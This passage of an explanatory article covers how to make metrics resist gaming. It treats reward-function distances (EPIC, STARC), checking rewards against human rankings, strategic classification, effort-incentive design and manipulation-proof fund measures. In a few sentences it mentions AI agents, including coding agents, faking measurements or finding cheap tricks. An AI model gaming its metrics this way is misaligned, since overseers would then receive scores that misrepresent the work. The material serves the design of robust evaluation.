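False alarms do little harm when a filter is used this way, because they lead only to an assessment. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because models below the threshold aren't automatically assessed. There were probably few misses in the early 2020s, when developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. Distillation and run-time computation make misses more likely, so regulators depend more on their power to designate individual models, which requires someone to measure what those models can do.

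## How can a metric be made to withstand cheap changes?

The company that paid for closed bugs could stop its team from planting bugs by making it harder or by reducing the bonus. Metric designers can also convert equivalent things to one standard form before measuring them, to remove arbitrary differences. They can predict how people or agents will respond to a rule and set the rule accordingly. They can combine measurements so that honest work raises the score faster than any trick.

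### Comparing rewards in a standard form

Counting distinct bugs instead of reports reduces the reports to a standard form, in which ten reports of one bug count as one. Researchers need a similar standard form to check whether a learned reward function is close to the true one. Subtracting one function from the other can mislead them, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping can change nearly every number without changing the best policy.

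Researchers usually check a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent goes to A and passes the check. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to argue for comparing the rewards directly, and they propose a method for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

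The first step cancels any shaping. If rewards depend only on the current state *s* and the next state *s′*, it replaces each reward *R*(*s*, *s′*) with

*C*(*s*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *s′*) + γ*m*(*s′*) − *m*(*s*) − γ*M*.

Here *m*(*s*) is the average reward for a step from *s* to a randomly chosen state, and *M* is the average over all steps. Raising the potential of *s* lowers *R*(*s*, *s′*) and *m*(*s*) by the same amount, so the change cancels. The second step computes the correlation *r* between the two standardised rewards, which doesn't depend on their units. The distance, √((1 − *r*)/2), runs from 0 for rewards that match perfectly to 1 for exact opposites.

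Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move between a hallway and a room, with γ = 0.5. One reward function gives a reward of 4 for entering the room. Another doubles that reward and adds a potential of 2 in the room.

| Step | Pays for entering | Doubled and shaped | Standard form of "pays for entering" | Standard form of "doubled and shaped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in hallway | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
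| Enter room | 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Leave room | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay in room | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each number in the last column is twice the number to its left, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. A reward that gives 4 for every step ending in the room is at a distance of 0.53 from the reward for entering. These two rewards differ because the first makes the agent stay in the room and the second makes it go in and out.

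In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters when the agent can slip, because under one of the rewards it should then accept a penalty of 1 to stay away from squares with a penalty of 4.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent loses by optimizing one instead of the other, even in an untested environment. The proof requires the comparison to include the steps that the optimized agents will take. To show what happens otherwise, the researchers built a maze reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except at a spot that agents rarely visit, where it is higher.

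| Reward used in training | Distance from true reward, random agent's steps | Distance, random and expert steps mixed | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Measured on the random agent's steps, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, but it produced a far worse policy. EPIC removes the arbitrary differences between rewards, but it can't detect a difference on steps the tester never samples. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the opposite concern, that EPIC's averages include steps outside a learned reward's training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate.

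### A guarantee in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also cancel differences between rewards that average out. One version starts from any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and computes *V*(*s*), the expected return from each state. It then replaces the reward for each action with the average, over the action's possible outcomes, of

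*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

The remaining steps divide all the numbers by their overall size and measure the distance between the two results. For the reward for entering the room, this formula gives the same standard form as EPIC. STARC and EPIC differ when an action has several possible outcomes. In the simulated icy corridor, rewards of 5 for both outcomes have the same average as rewards of 105 and −95. STARC treats these two reward functions as identical, and they do rank every policy in that corridor the same way.

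Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance between a proxy reward and the true reward bounds how much true return can be lost by switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high. Measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, the loss is at most a constant times the distance, and some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

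EPIC has neither property. Suppose a robot can take a corridor, which gives a reward of 1,001 or −999 with equal chance, or a detour, which gives 0. The corridor is better by 1 point on average. A proxy that lowers both corridor rewards by 2, to 999 and −1,001, makes the detour better by 1 point. The two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is close to 0, but a robot optimizing the proxy would choose the wrong route. EPIC's guarantee limits the loss relative to the size of the rewards, which is about 1,000 here, while the two routes differ by only 1 point on average. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically.

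Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates of the STARC distance are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the actual distance is 0. The task compared four rewards with the true one, and the estimates still ranked them in the expected order, with the shaped copy closest and the negated reward furthest.

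STARC's extra precision depends on knowing the environment. If the distance is computed with the simulator's probabilities, it is 0 for the two corridor rewards, even though they are not equivalent in a real corridor with different odds. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance for the environment where the reward will be used. If that environment isn't known yet, EPIC is safer in this respect because it still distinguishes the two rewards.

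### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions, but a designer with a new task usually has only one and wants to know whether it is right. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) instead compares the reward with a person's preferences. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking of pairs of runs agrees with the person's. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1.

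In one example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Examining the mismatched pair also shows how to fix the reward, since any crash reward below −90 would rank the risky car below the parked one.

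The coefficient uses only the order of returns, so changing their unit or zero point doesn't affect it. Potential-based shaping is also guaranteed not to affect it in endless runs, but only if the compared runs have the same starting state or the same probability distribution over starting states. Otherwise, a designer could change the coefficient by giving some starting states a higher potential.

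In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, those who saw the coefficient picked the reward that trained better agents 93% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the reward functions. The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure the researchers used to judge the agents. A real expert would make mistakes and would need time to rank the runs. Muslimani and colleagues also advise including runs with very different kinds of behaviour, since a reward can agree with a person on every run tested and still fail elsewhere.

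### Planning for the response

Standard forms work when the designer can say exactly which things are equivalent. A school that predicts a child's success from the number of books at home can't recover the number the family had before it bought more. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between a rule-maker and the people the rule classifies. The rule-maker publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if they would gain more from being accepted than they would lose by changing. The rule-maker anticipates this and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

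Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books tend to do well, a place at the school is worth $204 to a family, and books cost $5 each. A family will then buy at most 40 books to get in. With a threshold of 100, families who own 60 books can buy 40 more and qualify. Raising the threshold to 140 limits admission to families who already own at least 100.

| Threshold | Price of a book | Families accepted, by books they had before |
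|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 | 60 or more |
| 140 | $5 | 100 or more |
| 140 | $1 | All |

The higher threshold restores the school's accuracy as long as its estimate of the price is right. But to get a place it already deserved, a family with 100 books must spend $200 on books it doesn't want. Milli, Miller and colleagues prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) that if looking more qualified always takes more money or effort, any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores strategic behaviour also increases the burden on qualified people. That burden can be uneven. If a family far from a bookshop effectively pays $10 a book, it will buy at most 20, so it must start with 120 books instead of 100. Milli and colleagues suggest that institutions should often choose a threshold between the two extremes.

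Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is how much more the new state costs than the old one, as with books. They tested it on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can lengthen a review with almost no effort, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the spam. In simulations, their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier after even a small amount of gaming. The assumed costs were rough guesses, though the rule kept its advantage when they were somewhat wrong.

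For arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore studies rules that are only locally optimal. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that the simpler cost model makes moving between any two states free in at least one direction. Giving away books takes no effort, but switching between a long, careful answer and a short, confident one may take effort in both directions.

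A rule-maker could keep the rule secret instead, but Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work it out from the decisions.

### Making honest work the best use of effort

Raising a threshold makes a trick take more effort but doesn't encourage improvement. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) examine when an evaluator who observes only the results can get people to put their effort into the right activity.

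Their main example is a student with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If each score counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies, even though studying is the slower way to raise either score. With these numbers, the student studies whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds and homework makes up the rest.

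To see when no weights work, suppose that an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. The student can get the same scores from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and has 20 minutes left to raise them further. Whatever grading rule the teacher chooses, as long as higher scores never lower the grade, the student won't study. In general, the teacher can get the student to study if and only if

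(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1,

with all points counted per hour. With 2 and 3 points, the sum is 4/3, and with 1 and 3 it is 2/3.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any such grading rule produces the desired mix of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. So if no weighted sum works, a more elaborate formula won't help, and the evaluator has to observe something new. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food brings both real reviews and real visits, so a review site gains from measuring both. A developer could apply the same idea to coding agents by adding measurements that each take a separate trick to fake but that a working program satisfies all at once.

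The evaluator has to know how much each activity raises each score, and people have to know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who are unsure about the rule or about how their efforts affect the features.

### Which changes count as improvement?

In the classroom model, the teacher already knows that studying is improvement and cheating isn't. The company that screened engineers by their open-source contributions didn't know which changes were improvements, and Miller and colleagues proved that it can't reliably reward improvement without that knowledge.

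The proof uses the designer to find which variables cause which. Suppose a researcher knows that contributions and skill are related but not which causes the other. The researcher asks the designer for a rule that raises skill when applicants can easily change only their contributions. A reliable designer finds such a rule if contributions build skill, and reports failure if skill leads to contributions, because then no rule can work. Repeating this for each pair of related variables gives the direction of every cause. Observational data alone generally can't settle these directions, so the designer must have used experiments or assumptions.

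A company could run the experiment by paying a random half of its applicants to contribute for three months and then testing everyone's skill. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later methods that learn causes from how people react to a series of published rules, though these methods predict numbers rather than yes-or-no decisions.

Whether a measurement encourages gaming depends on how hard each change is to make, as well as on what causes the desired quality. A designer therefore can't avoid gaming just by measuring causes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule uses only an effect of the desired quality and still produces improvement, because changing the effect together with a cause is easier than changing the effect alone. For instance, a polished portfolio doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but if practising makes a portfolio much easier to produce,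 a company that judges portfolios will get applicants who practise.

### A precedent from finance

Investors have long rated fund managers by the Sharpe ratio, which is the fund's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If a manager borrows to double every investment, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the ratio stays the same. Borrowing therefore doesn't change the ratio as long as the manager keeps leverage constant.

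A manager can raise the Sharpe ratio without any skill by varying leverage. Suppose the safe asset earns nothing, and the market rises 20% or falls 10% each year with equal probability. A manager holds the market for six years, two good and four bad, and earns an average return of 0. If the next six years are three good and three bad, the twelve-year Sharpe ratio will be 0.17. If the manager doubles the investment for those next six years, the ratio will be 0.21, because the poor results of the first six years carry less weight relative to the larger gains and losses that follow.

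Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, asked what a measure must look like if a manager with no information can't expect to raise it by departing from the market. With annual returns, their answer is

Θ = (1/(1 − *k*)) × log of the average of [(1 + fund return)/(1 + safe return)]^(1 − *k*).

The number *k* sets how heavily the measure penalises risk. The evaluator chooses *k* so that an uninformed manager gets the best expected score by holding the market, which in this example requires a *k* of about 2.41. Each year contributes to the average through the same formula, so a manager's past results don't change the best choice for next year.

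| Leverage in the last six years | Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.1% |
| Double | 0.21 | −1.0% |

This protection required giving up the Sharpe ratio's invariance to leverage. In a record with equal numbers of good and bad years, doubling the investment throughout leaves the Sharpe ratio at 0.33 but lowers the new measure from 2.4% to 0.3%. Leverage changes the new measure, but it can't lift an unskilled manager's score above the market's. When a metric is being optimized, preventing unearned gains can matter more than keeping the score constant.

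The guarantee concerns expected scores. A manager can sell insurance against market crashes and collect a steady income for years. At fair prices, this doesn't raise the expected score, because the measure penalises large losses heavily. But if the record ends before a crash, the manager will look skilled on any measure computed from it.

### When a metric ignores too much

Making a metric insensitive to more changes can also make it insensitive to changes that matter. For example, if a grader must give the same score to any two medical answers that differ by at most one word, it must score "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" the same.

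Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this fault in image classifiers trained to keep their answers when a few pixels were altered or many were changed slightly. With changes no larger than the training allowed for, they turned one handwritten digit into another in the eyes of human judges, but the classifiers' answers stayed the same. Training against meaningless changes had made the classifiers worse at detecting meaningful ones, because the size of a change in pixels was a poor guide to whether it mattered.

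*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found the same trade-off in language models that judge whether two sentences agree or mean the same thing. Standard training against harmless edits could make the models more likely to miss small edits that changed the right answer. Training on both kinds of edit reduced both errors. Reward models trained to give paraphrases similar scores also lost some accuracy on the original answers. Testers should therefore check each new invariance against pairs that look similar but differ in substance.

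The designer's list of moves is also never complete. In the maze, catching Mirage required sampling the far side of the wall, and new attacks often succeeded against patched benchmarks. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, a grading rule works against the activities in the model, but a student may discover one that the teacher left out. A new activity that earned 3 points per hour on each score would make studying pointless under every rule the teacher could choose.

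Even with a complete list, the money or effort each trick takes can change. The book threshold that worked at $5 a book accepted everyone at $1, and a more capable AI agent can similarly find a trick easier. In the classroom, the student's choice depends on how much effort cheating takes relative to studying. If a new tool doubles the points per hour from every activity, equal weights still make studying the best choice. If it helps only with cheating and copying, the student keeps studying until those yield more than 4 points an hour. Beyond that, no weights can restore the incentive to study, and the teacher needs a different kind of test.
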